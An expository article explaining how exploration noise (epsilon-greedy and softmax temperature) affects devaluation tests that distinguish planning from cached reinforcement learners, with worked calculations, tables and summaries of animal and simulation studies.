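# Exploration noise and random action selection in devaluation tests of reinforcement learners

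## What a devaluation test measures, and where randomness enters

A devaluation test checks whether an agent still performs a learned action after the outcome of that action has lost its value. Psychologists devised it for rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because pressing has become an automatic response to the lever. Making the food worthless separates the two possibilities, since a rat that presses for the food should stop. Researchers can run the same test on reinforcement learners, computer programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many of these programs choose their actions partly at random, so a program may still press now and then after its values have changed, or seem to slow down when they have not.

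### The procedure

In training, the agent learns an action that earns an outcome, such as a rat pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then devalues the food while the lever is out of reach, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat can press the lever freely but gets no food, a condition psychologists call extinction.

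Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran the whole sequence with 27 mice that pressed a lever for chocolate or vanilla liquid food. After the same early training, one group had two days on a schedule that rewarded presses at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds, and the other group had seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for, and before the other, to the alternative flavour, so that general fullness could not explain a difference. Each mouse then had ten minutes at the lever without cues or rewards. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while the overtrained mice showed no difference between the two tests.

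The devaluation is kept away from the lever because a rat that pressed and then fell ill could learn that pressing goes badly without knowing what pressing produces. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate this with a 1982 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Adams, whose rats stopped pressing for sucrose after separate pairings of sucrose with illness. A rule that merely repeats rewarded actions predicts no drop in pressing, because illness never followed a press.

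Withholding the outcome during the test matters for the same reason. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press for food while hungry. The experimenter then fed half of them until they were full. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones when no food arrived, but stopped within a few trials when presses delivered food. They had only eaten this food while hungry, so they had to learn that it was worth little to them when full. A test that delivered food would have recorded sensitivity to the devaluation that the rats acquired during the test.

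The same rats show that an agent can keep responding without acting from habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives two conditions for a change in an outcome's value to affect an action directly: the agent knows that the action produces the outcome, and it can evaluate the outcome against its current needs and use that evaluation in deciding. If the agent keeps pressing, at least one condition has failed. Researchers who work with animals usually interpret persistent pressing as habit, a response that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

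That interpretation is less certain in people. De Wit and her co-authors tried five times to produce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining them, and failed each time. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many apparent habits in such studies came from people who still wanted the devalued snack. They used money instead, and told participants that one of two outcomes would now cost them money. Most of the 107 participants adjusted, and persistent responding was associated with signs that the devaluation had not worked, such as misunderstanding the instructions. Some experimenters therefore check the devaluation by offering the outcomes directly, which can also be done in machine experiments. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants who could collect coins freely took an average of 5.41 still-valuable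 coins and 0.6 devalued ones.

An artificial agent that keeps responding after devaluation may also have come to treat a means as an end. Rigoli describes rats for which a visual cue had regularly preceded food. After experimenters paired the food with sickness, the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so the cue had become valuable in itself. A similar change in a machine would matter in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent produces highly undesirable outcomes because it treats instrumental goals (means) as terminal goals (ends). There is also some evidence that learned values outlast their purpose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in two stages kept valuing features of the first stage's goal even when the second stage's objective no longer included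 them. But a machine that keeps pressing may only be using an outdated estimate of the reward for pressing, which a little experience would correct. If the test gives no feedback, experimenters cannot distinguish this case from one in which pressing has become an end.

### Planning agents and cached agents

The value of an action, written Q, is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish two broad ways to arrive at Q. A planning agent (the technical term is model-based) holds a model of what each action leads to and a record of what each result is worth, and computes Q from them. A cached agent (model-free) stores Q itself and adjusts the stored number through experience. For a task in which every choice ends with one reward, the adjustment is

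Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

where r is the reward that just followed the action and η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If no new r follows the action, Q stays where it is.

An invented press-or-wait task illustrates the difference, using calculated values rather than experimental results. Pressing earns an outcome worth 1 but carries a penalty of 0.1, and waiting earns 0. After enough training, both agents value pressing at 0.9. The value gap, meaning the value of the trained action minus the value of the alternative, is therefore also 0.9. Devaluation then makes the outcome worth 0. The planning agent recomputes the value of pressing as 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, while the cached agent still values it at 0.9. If each agent takes the action with the higher value, which is called greedy choice, the planning agent waits and the cached agent presses.

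| | Value gap before | Value gap after | Greedy choice before | Greedy choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 0.9 | −0.1 | always press | never press |
| Cached agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | always press | always press |

Without the 0.1 penalty for pressing, the planning agent would have a gap of exactly zero after devaluation, and its behaviour would depend on how the programmer had decided to break ties. Even with the penalty, the agent has a strong reason to press before devaluation but only a slight reason to stop afterwards. Greedy choice hides this asymmetry because any gap below zero produces the same result.

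The update rule also shows how feedback would affect the test. Suppose the cached agent keeps learning with η = 0.1, and each press now brings a net reward of −0.1. Its stored value falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after one press and to 0.71 after two, and it drops below zero after 22. From then on the cached agent waits too, so its behavior no longer distinguishes it from the planning agent. Leaving out the outcome, as experimenters do with rats, would not help, because the agent would still receive the press penalty of 0.1 and learn the same thing as it would from a worthless outcome. For a machine, "without feedback" therefore has to mean with learning switched off. Experimenters cannot do that to a rat, which is one reason animal experiments compare the devalued outcome with a still-valuable one under the same extinction conditions.

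A planning agent changes its behavior immediately only if its record of the outcome's value has changed. For that to happen, the agent must encounter the outcome after devaluation, or someone must tell it the new value or edit the record. If the experimenter only changes the outcome's value in the environment's code, a planning agent that has not yet encountered the devalued outcome will press exactly as before.

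Some agents fit neither description. In an architecture called DYNA, which Gershman and his co-authors discuss, stored values control behaviour, but a model of the environment retrains them between episodes by replaying and simulating experience. If such an agent has idle time after devaluation, its stored values can change without another press. Carvalho and colleagues describe agents that store predictions of which states will follow (the successor representation) and combine them with current rewards when they choose. Such an agent can respond to devaluation without planning step by step, so sensitivity to devaluation does not prove planning. The link between habits and cached values is also disputed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites newer accounts in which repetition itself builds habits, with no stored value involved.

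### From values to counted choices

Planning and cached agents differ in their values, but experimenters usually count presses. A selection rule turns the agent's learned values into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The choices that the experimenter counts are random draws from that policy. Experimenters use a devaluation test to infer values from these choices, and the inference is straightforward only when neither the selection rule nor the random sampling adds effects of its own.

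Greedy choice comes close to that ideal because the agent always takes the action with the higher value. Randomness first enters at the policy, since most selection rules that learners use in training follow the values less strictly. An epsilon-greedy agent ignores its values on a fixed share of choices, and a softmax agent favours the better action more strongly as the value gap grows. Both rules leave the worse action some probability, so a planning agent that values pressing at −0.1 will still press sometimes.

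Randomness enters again when the agent draws its choices. An agent that presses with probability 0.3 averages 30 presses in 100 opportunities, but the standard deviation is about 4.6, so counts of 25 or 35 are unremarkable. A longer test shrinks this sampling error relative to the total but doesn't reduce the randomness in the policy. Even a million opportunities would only give the experimenter a very precise estimate of the probability, without showing why it is above zero.

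Computational models of habit already have this structure. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) simulates the rat experiments with a model that plans only when the expected benefit outweighs the time planning takes. The model responds to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. A softmax rule chooses the action, whether the values come from planning or habit. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) also uses a softmax rule, as an "observation model" that connects calculated values to the choices people made.

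Their data also show why raw response counts need careful interpretation. In one task, 28 people had to respond to pictures that led to still-valuable outcomes and hold back on pictures that led to devalued ones. They responded on 15.8% of the devalued trials. In a control task, the experimenters crossed out the pictures themselves, so nobody had to think about outcomes. People still responded on 8.2% of the trials where they should have held back, and these lapses can't be failures to take an outcome's value into account. Some of the 15.8% probably has the same origin, but it is hard to say how much because the tasks differ in difficulty. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, a later study of people, reports a related limitation. Its design had only two response options, so it could not easily separate habitual slips from random errors. The press-or-wait task also has only two options.

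Residual responding here means any performance of the trained action that remains after devaluation, whatever its cause.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is a difference. The devaluation effect is the probability of the trained action before devaluation minus its probability after:

devaluation effect = P(press before) − P(press after)

When both agents choose greedily, this measure is 1 for the planning agent and 0 for the cached agent. Gershman et al. use a measure of the same form, the change in the probability of choosing an action between two phases of their experiment.

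Many studies compare valued and devalued outcomes within the test instead. Sjoerds and colleagues subtract the percentage of responses on devalued trials from the percentage on valued trials, which gave 82.2 − 15.8, or about 66 points, in their sample. Animal researchers, whose subjects press at very different rates, tend to prefer ratios. Manusky and colleagues divide presses on the devalued day by total presses on both days, so 0.5 means no sensitivity and 0 means the mouse did not press at all on the devalued day. The rat study *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* divides the difference between valued and devalued presses by their sum, so 0 means no sensitivity and 1 means complete sensitivity. The two ratios contain the same information, since the second equals one minus twice the first.

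Ratios and differences can disagree. Suppose one agent presses with probability 0.9 for a valued outcome and 0.3 for a devalued one, while another presses with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Both score 0.25 on the mouse ratio, but their devaluation effects are 0.6 and 0.2. A ratio discards the overall level of responding, which is sensible when that level reflects how energetic a mouse is, but less so when it reflects the selection rule a programmer chose.

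The choice of baseline matters less for machines than for animals. A rat may slow down between training and test because it is full, tired or no longer getting food, and comparison with a valued outcome controls for these general changes. Vázquez-Millán's team goes further and subtracts the before-to-after change for the devalued outcome from the change for the valued one. If a program's learning is off and its selection rule stays fixed, an untouched copy has the same policy before and after the devaluation phase, so the simple before-minus-after difference is enough to isolate the effect of devaluation.

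### A devaluation experiment for machines

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, November 2026) proposes carrying the rat procedure over to AI agents almost stage by stage, with compulsive behaviour as a worked case. Two identical copies of an agent learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test gives no feedback, so the agent learns nothing from it. Schulz and Scheuber state that nobody has run the experiment, and the results they list are predictions.

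Those predictions distinguish between two explanations of compulsion. If goal-directed control is weak, the agent should ignore devaluation after both brief and long training, and it should have poor knowledge of which response earns which outcome. If habit is excessive, the agent should become insensitive to devaluation only after long training, and it should still know which response earns which outcome. A further step would silence the pathway from cue to response inside the network, which should restore sensitivity only in the habit case. This silencing step is given the most weight because a task this simple has many possible solutions and behaviour alone rules out few of them. It is possible only if the agent's goal-directed and habit components can be told apart.

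Schulz and Scheuber note that identical copies given identical input need not act alike, because a learner picks each move at random from the options its training left open, so they compare repeated runs. Repeated runs account for chance variation in the results but don't remove the randomness in the policy, and Schulz and Scheuber don't include random action selection in their list of alternative explanations that an experiment should exclude. This omission matters most when comparing brief and long training. Many training procedures reduce exploration over time, so the two copies could differ in how randomly they act as well as in what they have learned. Either could cause a difference in residual responding.

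## Epsilon-greedy exploration: a fixed rate of random responding

An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most, but with probability epsilon (ε) it ignores its values and picks uniformly among all its actions. Programmers add the random choices so that the agent keeps trying actions it ranks low, since some of them may be better than its estimates suggest. The random pick can also land on the top-ranked action. With K actions, each one gets an equal share of the random picks, ε/K, and the top-ranked action gets the remaining 1 − ε as well:

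P(top-ranked action) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(any other action) = ε/K

With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse action on 5% of its choices, not 10%.

### The floor and the smaller effect

If an agent is fully sensitive to devaluation, the trained action loses its top rank and its probability drops from 1 − ε + ε/K to ε/K. It can't drop any further, however worthless the outcome becomes. That makes ε/K the noise floor, the rate at which the agent would perform the action through random selection alone. The devaluation effect of a fully sensitive agent is therefore:

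(1 − ε + ε/K) − ε/K = 1 − ε

In the press-or-wait task with ε = 0.1, devaluation lowers the planning agent's pressing rate from 95% to 5%, an effect of 0.9. The cached agent presses 95% of the time before and after, so its effect is zero. The two agents are still easy to tell apart, as long as the planning agent's remaining 5% isn't mistaken for a trace of habit.

The 5% rate also doesn't depend on how bad pressing has become. The planning agent now values pressing at −0.1, but it would press just as often at −100, because the rule uses only the ranking of the actions. In a single state with fixed values, the agent can press at only two rates, 5% and 95%. If pressing ranks first in a fraction f of the visited states, the press rate pooled across those states is ε/K + f(1 − ε). A pooled rate of 30% therefore gives f = (0.30 − 0.05)/0.9, or about 28%. In a test long enough to rule out sampling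 error, random selection alone can't explain that rate.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

Some scoring rules raise the floor that random responding puts under the response rate. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and counts as "responded" if the agent presses at least once. After devaluation, the planning agent waits on any given step with probability 0.95, and on all 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. So about 64% of its episodes count as responses, although waiting has the higher value at every step. Before devaluation, practically every episode counts, so the devaluation effect on this measure is only about 0.36.

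The same calculation for smaller values of ε, again with two actions:

| ε | Presses per step after devaluation | 20-step episodes with at least one press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 1% |

Longer episodes make the problem worse. With ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, more than 99% of the planning agent's episodes would contain a press. Counting a 20-step episode only if it contains at least three presses lowers the figure from 64% to 7.5%. The simplest remedy is to report the share of steps on which the agent pressed, which averages 5% regardless of episode length.

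### More actions and longer routes

Adding actions lowers the floor because the random picks spread over more of them. With ε = 0.1 and ten actions, the agent performs each low-ranked action on 1% of steps, while the devaluation effect of a fully sensitive agent stays at 0.9. The floor is 1% if only one action counts as the response and 3% if three of the ten operate the lever.

The floor falls much faster when the outcome lies several steps away. Suppose a task has four actions and the agent must make three particular moves in a row. If another action has the highest value at every step, the agent makes each required move with probability 0.025 and completes the sequence by chance once in 64,000 attempts. Random choices also interrupt the sequence before devaluation, when the required moves have the highest values. The agent then makes each one with probability 0.925 and completes the sequence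 only 79% of the time, so the largest possible devaluation effect is about 0.79.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the agent can change course after each step. If the first move takes the agent through a one-way door into a corridor whose only exit passes through the outcome, a single random step commits it to reaching the outcome, and the floor is back at 2.5% per visit to the door. An experimenter who wants a low floor should count the random choices needed to reach the outcome, which may be fewer than the steps on the route.

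### Epsilon inside the learned values

In some learners ε also changes the values themselves. When an action leads to another choice, the agent has to estimate what that later choice will bring. Q-learning, a standard method for cached agents, assumes that the best available action will follow:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Sarsa, another standard method, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its random actions. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of greedy behaviour even though the agent sometimes acts at random.

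In the basic press-or-wait task, no choice follows the press, so Q-learning and Sarsa both value pressing at 0.9. Their values differ if the agent must first enter a room to reach the lever. With ε = 0.1 and no discounting, Q-learning values entering at 0.9, while Sarsa's estimate averages 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 because it includes the 5% of visits on which the agent fails to press.

That difference is small, but it grows near a harmful outcome. In a textbook grid world called cliff walking, each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off through a random move. Sarsa collects more reward during training because it learns a longer path further from the edge. With four possible moves, an agent on the edge has a 0.025 probability of randomly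 stepping off at each step, so it loses an average of 2.5 per step to falls. Moving the route up one row adds only two steps.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out the same danger in the Atari game Q*bert, where a single wrong action can make the player fall off the pyramid and lose a life.

A devaluation test can run into this problem when the outcome becomes harmful rather than worthless. Suppose entering the lever room earns 0.1 and the outcome is now worth −10, so pressing is worth −10.1. Two planning agents have the same correct information, and both take the test with ε = 0.1, so each presses at random on 5% of its visits to the room. The first plans as Q-learning does, assuming it will wait once inside, so it values entering at 0.1 and goes in. The second allows for its own random presses, values entering at 0.1 − 0.05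 × 10.1, or about −0.4, and stays out. The first agent enters on 95% of trials and therefore presses on 4.75% of all trials. The second enters only at random, on 5% of trials, and presses on 0.25%. Although neither agent has a habit, the first shows 19 times as much residual responding.

Setting ε to zero for the test would stop the random presses but leave the learned values unchanged. A Sarsa agent trained with ε = 0.1 would still take the detour around the cliff, even though it no longer risked falling. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) applied learning that allows for future random actions to five Atari games in which, as on the cliff, one wrong action can suddenly end the episode. The agents trained with ε = 0.01 and scored better in evaluation, where ε was 0.001. The paper also proves that lowering ε after training improves performance. However, most Atari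 games require precise play, and allowing for random actions can then hurt performance.

### Which ε the test uses

Early Atari researchers often kept some exploration in their tests, partly because, according to Machado and colleagues, epsilon-greedy policies tended to score better than greedy ones on these games. The best-known agent of that period was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning from 2015. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) followed DQN's original evaluation procedure and tested its agent on 30 games with ε = 0.05. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also used 0.05 with the original DQN settings, but 0.001 for the agents it compared with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN.

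*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) lists the original DQN's evaluation ε as 0.01, which conflicts with both of those papers and is probably a slip. The *Dopamine* software itself used 0.01 in training and 0.001 in evaluation, and Castro and colleagues found minimal difference between the two sets of scores. This suggests that the change matters little when comparing game scores, but in a devaluation test it cuts the minimum rate of random responding to a tenth.

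Other researchers turn exploration off during testing. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 during training and then tested with a greedy policy. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes both a small ε and a greedy policy as usual, depending on the benchmark.

Software defaults can determine, without the experimenter noticing, whether the agent explores during a test. In *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*, from the Stable-Baselines3 library of ready-made learners, ε falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then stays there. The `predict` function, which returns the trained agent's next action, keeps exploring at that rate unless the user asks for deterministic actions. The library's ready-made test function, documented in *Evaluation Helper*, uses deterministic actions by default.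 A planning agent with these settings would press in about 40% of 20-step episodes if the experimenter wrote a test loop around `predict`, and in none if the experimenter used the test function. RLlib, another library, also switches exploration off when it evaluates Q-learning agents, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*.

The exploration schedule also matters when an experimenter compares brief with long training. A copy of the agent saved 5% of the way through a Stable-Baselines3 run still has ε = 0.525, so with two actions it chooses the devalued one at random about 26% of the time. The fully trained copy does so 2.5% of the time. If both copies were fully sensitive to devaluation, the briefly trained one would look more habitual, whereas in mice it is overtraining that increases habitual responding.

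When an experimenter runs many copies of the task in parallel, `predict` makes a single random draw at each step to decide whether all of them explore. With 100 copies and ε = 0.05, the average is still the correct 2.5 presses per step, but the presses come in bursts of about 50 with none in between. The standard deviation is about 11, whereas independent choices would give 1.6, so error bars that treat the copies as independent would be far too narrow.

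### Measuring the floor

An experimenter who knows ε can calculate the floor on responding. When ε is uncertain, or the subject is an animal, the experimenter has to measure the floor, for example by counting responses when the subject has no reason to respond. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, did this with rats that had two levers available throughout each session. One combination of sound and light signalled that the first lever would earn sucrose pellets, and another signalled that the second would. The cues lasted two minutes, with gaps of about two minutes in which neither lever earned pellets. In the last three training sessions of their second experiment, one cue remained reliable, while pellets were available during only half of the other cue's presentations. Turner and Balleine then devalued the pellets for some rats with lithium chloride and gave the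 rest saline.

In the test without pellets, the rats pressed less during the unreliable cue than during the reliable one. Pressing that was already near its minimum could have hidden an effect of devaluation, so Turner and Balleine compared it with pressing in the gaps between cues. The rats pressed significantly less in the gaps than during either cue, whether or not the pellets had been devalued, so pressing still had room to fall. During the unreliable cue, rats with devalued pellets pressed the signalled lever less than the saline group did, but the two groups didn't differ on the other lever. Devaluation had no detectable effect during the reliable cue.

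A rat may press between cues because it still partly expects food, so the rate of pressing then probably overstates how often rats press for no reason. This makes it a conservative baseline.

A machine experiment can include a cleaner control for random pressing. The experimenter adds a dummy lever to the press-or-wait task, with a penalty of 0.1 per press and no reward. With three actions and ε = 0.1, both agents press the dummy lever on 3.3% of steps before and after devaluation. After devaluation, the planning agent presses the real lever at the same 3.3% rate, while the cached agent still presses it on 93.3% of steps. The experimenter can subtract the dummy rate from the real rate without knowing ε, which gives 0 for the planning agent and 0.9 for the cached agent.

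The comparison needs a reasonably long test. In 1,000 steps, the planning agent would press each lever about 33 times, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 8. An excess of ten presses on the real lever could easily arise by chance, but an excess of 30 would be unlikely to. The dummy lever gives the right baseline only because epsilon-greedy selection chooses all lower-ranked actions with equal probability, whatever their values.

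## Softmax temperature: responding that depends on the value gap

Under softmax selection, the probability of an action depends on its value and not just its rank. The rule turns each value into a positive weight and divides that weight by the total:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature. Many researchers use the inverse temperature, β = 1/τ, instead. As β grows without bound, the probability of the best action approaches 1, and as β approaches 0, all actions become equally likely (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*).

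With only two actions, the rule depends on the value gap alone:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−value gap/τ))

Dividing P(press) by P(wait) and taking the natural logarithm gives an even simpler form:

log-odds of pressing = value gap / τ

An experimenter who knows the temperature can calculate the value gap from the probability of a press. Adding the same amount to both values doesn't change this probability, because the gap stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten, so a temperature of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

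### Cheap and expensive mistakes

The main difference from epsilon-greedy selection is that a softmax agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Suppose waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth less. These are calculated press rates for an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and a softmax agent with τ = 0.5:

| Value of pressing | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5% | 45% |
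| −1 | 5% | 12% |
| −10 | 5% | practically 0% |

The softmax agent loses at most about 0.14 per choice on average from these presses, however bad pressing becomes, because it presses less as the gap widens. The epsilon-greedy agent's average loss keeps growing with the gap and reaches 5 per choice if pressing is worth −100. Softmax is therefore a safer way to explore when some actions are very bad. It is awkward in a devaluation test, though, because pressing for a worthless outcome loses little, so the agent may still press often.

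Under softmax, devaluation also changes how often the agent presses the dummy lever, which carries a penalty of 0.1 per press and never delivers a reward. With τ = 0.5 and three actions, the planning agent presses the dummy on 10% of steps before devaluation and 31% afterwards. The dummy's value hasn't changed, but the real lever's value has fallen, so the agent chooses the other actions more often. After devaluation it also presses the real lever on 31% of steps, because the two levers now have the same value. An experimenter who used the dummy rate from before devaluation as the noise floor afterwards would mistake about 21 percentage points of random pressing for habit.

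### Why a fully updated agent keeps pressing

In the press-or-wait task, devaluation lowers the planning agent's value gap from 0.9 to −0.1. The table shows the agent's calculated press rates for this task and for a variant in which devaluation makes the outcome harmful (worth −1), lowering the gap to −1.1.

| Temperature τ | Before devaluation | After, outcome worth 0 | After, outcome worth −1 |
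|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 27% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 47.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 54% | 49.5% | 45% |

At τ = 1, the planning agent presses on 47.5% of its choices, although its values are fully up to date. Pressing is now worse than waiting by only the cost of a press, and at this temperature that small difference barely moves the choice probabilities away from 50%. A cached agent would press 71% of the time, so the two agents still differ, but the planning agent's pressing is easy to mistake for a strong habit.

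Lowering the temperature reduces pressing, but it has to be lowered a lot. For the agent to wait on 95% of its choices, the value of waiting must exceed the value of pressing by about 2.9 times the temperature. If waiting is better by only 0.1, the temperature must be about 0.034 or less.

Making the outcome harmful gives a much clearer result because it moves the gap well below zero. At τ = 0.5, the planning agent's press rate falls by 76 percentage points, compared with 41 when the outcome is merely worthless. The cached agent presses 86% of the time in both cases. The harmful version tests something slightly different, though, because an agent could respond to a large loss and overlook a small one. An experimenter who wants to keep the outcome worthless can instead widen the gap by raising the penalty for pressing or giving the agent something better to do.

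### When a low temperature hides the change

A low temperature makes the result clearer only if devaluation reverses the ranking of the actions. Many agents may be sensitive to devaluation without reversing their ranking. Kool and colleagues model people's choices with a weighted average of planned and cached values. If an agent gives the planned value a weight of 0.4 and the cached value 0.6, devaluation reduces its value gap from 0.9 to 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.5. The gap would fall by the same amount in a pure planning agent if the outcome lost only 40% of its value.

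| Temperature τ | Press rate, gap 0.9 | Press rate, gap 0.5 | Devaluation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 99.995% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 73.1% | 12.7 |
| 1 | 71.1% | 62.2% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 54.5% | 52.5% | 2.0 |

Pressing is still clearly the better action after devaluation, and at τ = 0.05 that is enough for the agent to press almost every time. It would wait about once in 22,000 choices, so a test of ordinary length would record no change. At τ = 5, the press rates before and after devaluation are both close to 50%, because the agent hardly responds to values of this size. The drop in pressing is largest between these temperatures, at 12.8 percentage points when τ is about 0.44.

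The devaluation effect peaks at an intermediate temperature whenever the value gap shrinks but keeps its sign. If the gap changes sign, as it does for the pure planning agent in the original task, the effect grows toward 100 points as the temperature falls. An experimenter who doesn't know in advance which will happen can't choose a temperature that suits both cases.

Effects measured at different temperatures are also not comparable. The 40% planning agent has an effect of 12.7 points at τ = 0.5, while a pure planning agent has an effect of 12.3 points at τ = 2 and 5 points at τ = 5. Comparing the raw effects would suggest that the two agents are about equally sensitive if the pure planning agent was tested at τ = 2, and would wrongly suggest that the pure planning agent is less sensitive if it was tested at τ = 5. Ideally, the experimenter would test both agents at the same temperature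 and on the same reward scale. Animals and people have no temperature setting to read off, so the researcher has to estimate it from their choices.

Running a simulation over a range of temperatures is a partial remedy. Kool and colleagues did this to study a different question, whether planning earns more reward in a two-stage gambling task. They varied the inverse temperature β from 0 to 10, along with the learning rate and the weight on planning. In the original version of the task, more planning did not increase reward at any setting. In a later variant, planning helped slightly, but only when β was high and the learning rate was low. A simulation of that variant at a single high temperature would have missed the benefit.

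### Temperature in the standard simulations of habit

The best-known computational account of devaluation uses a softmax rule. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005), a simulated rat has to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a reward. Any other sequence ends the trial without reward. A planning system and a cached system each estimate the probability that an action will eventually bring reward, and each tracks the uncertainty of its estimate as a variance. For each action, the model uses the estimate with the lower variance, and a softmax rule then chooses among the actions.

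Early in training the planning system is more certain, because it can apply each new experience to every action at once, while the cached system passes information back one step at a time. With more training the cached system catches up. Daw and colleagues also add uncertainty to the planning system for each step it searches, to represent the difficulty of planning. The lever press is two steps from the food, and after long training the cached system controls it. The magazine entry is only one step away, and the planning system keeps control of it. Devaluation therefore reduces lever pressing after short training but not after long training, and it reduces magazine entries after both.

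The arbitration rule compares only variances, so the inverse temperature does not affect it. Devaluation leaves the press probability unchanged at every temperature if the cached system supplies the value of pressing, and lowers it if the planning system does. Daw and colleagues point out that softmax selection guarantees this fall for any reduction in value, but the fall can be very small, as the 0.005-point effect above illustrates. Their article's main text gives no number for β and reports response rates relative to the non-devalued level, so the pattern is easier to interpret than the size of the drop. They say they aimed for a unified explanation of the animal results, which are themselves rather qualitative, instead of a close numerical fit.

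The task also limits how far pressing can fall. Values in this model are probabilities of reward, so none can be negative. After devaluation, pressing and entering the magazine without pressing first both have a value of about zero. Softmax gives two actions of equal value a probability of one half each, at any temperature. Even an ideal planning agent that had pressed on every trial would therefore still press at about 50% of its original rate.

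Daw and colleagues also simulated a version with a second action, pulling a chain, that earned a different food. In this version, pressing remained sensitive to devaluation after long training. They attribute this to the planning system, which stays more certain when the agent has to spread its experience over more actions and outcomes. But the second food also lets pressing fall below 50% after devaluation, because the agent has a more valuable alternative. Suppose an ideal planning agent has τ = 0.2 and each food is worth 1. Devaluation lowers pressing from 99% to 50% with the lever alone, and from 50% to 0.7% with the chain available. The sizes of these drops shouldn't be compared directly, because the agent is equally sensitive to devaluation in both versions. The explanation in terms of uncertainty isn't undermined by this calculation, since a cached agent would show no drop in either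 version.

Keramati and colleagues kept the press-then-enter task and changed the arbitration rule. Their cached system holds a range of likely values for each action. If the ranges for two actions overlap, planning to find the true values might change the agent's choice, so the model calculates how much reward planning is expected to add. It compares this gain with the reward forgone during planning, which is the average reward rate multiplied by the planning time. As training goes on, the ranges separate and the expected gain falls below the forgone reward, so the agent stops planning. In the simulations this happened after almost 100 rewarded trials. Keramati and colleagues changed the food's value from 1 to −1 after either 40 or 240 trials and averaged the results over 3,000 runs.

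With β set to 1, the model pressed at most about 60% of the time before devaluation. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing to 50% after short training but caused no sharp change after long training. The goal-directed and habitual agents therefore differ by only about ten percentage points. Averaging over 3,000 runs makes that difference clear, but in a single agent with 100 choices before devaluation and 100 after, a ten-point fall would have a standard error of about seven points.

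Keramati and colleagues attribute the 60% ceiling to the high values that their discount factor of 0.95 produces, and note that a higher β would raise it. But high values alone can't be the reason, because softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two actions' values. A better explanation is that this difference is small. The task restarts after each sequence, so entering the magazine too early only delays the next reward by one step. If every action takes one time step, the ideal values are about 9.74 for pressing and 9.26 for entering. With β = 1, a gap of 0.49 gives a press rate of 62%, close to the simulated figure.

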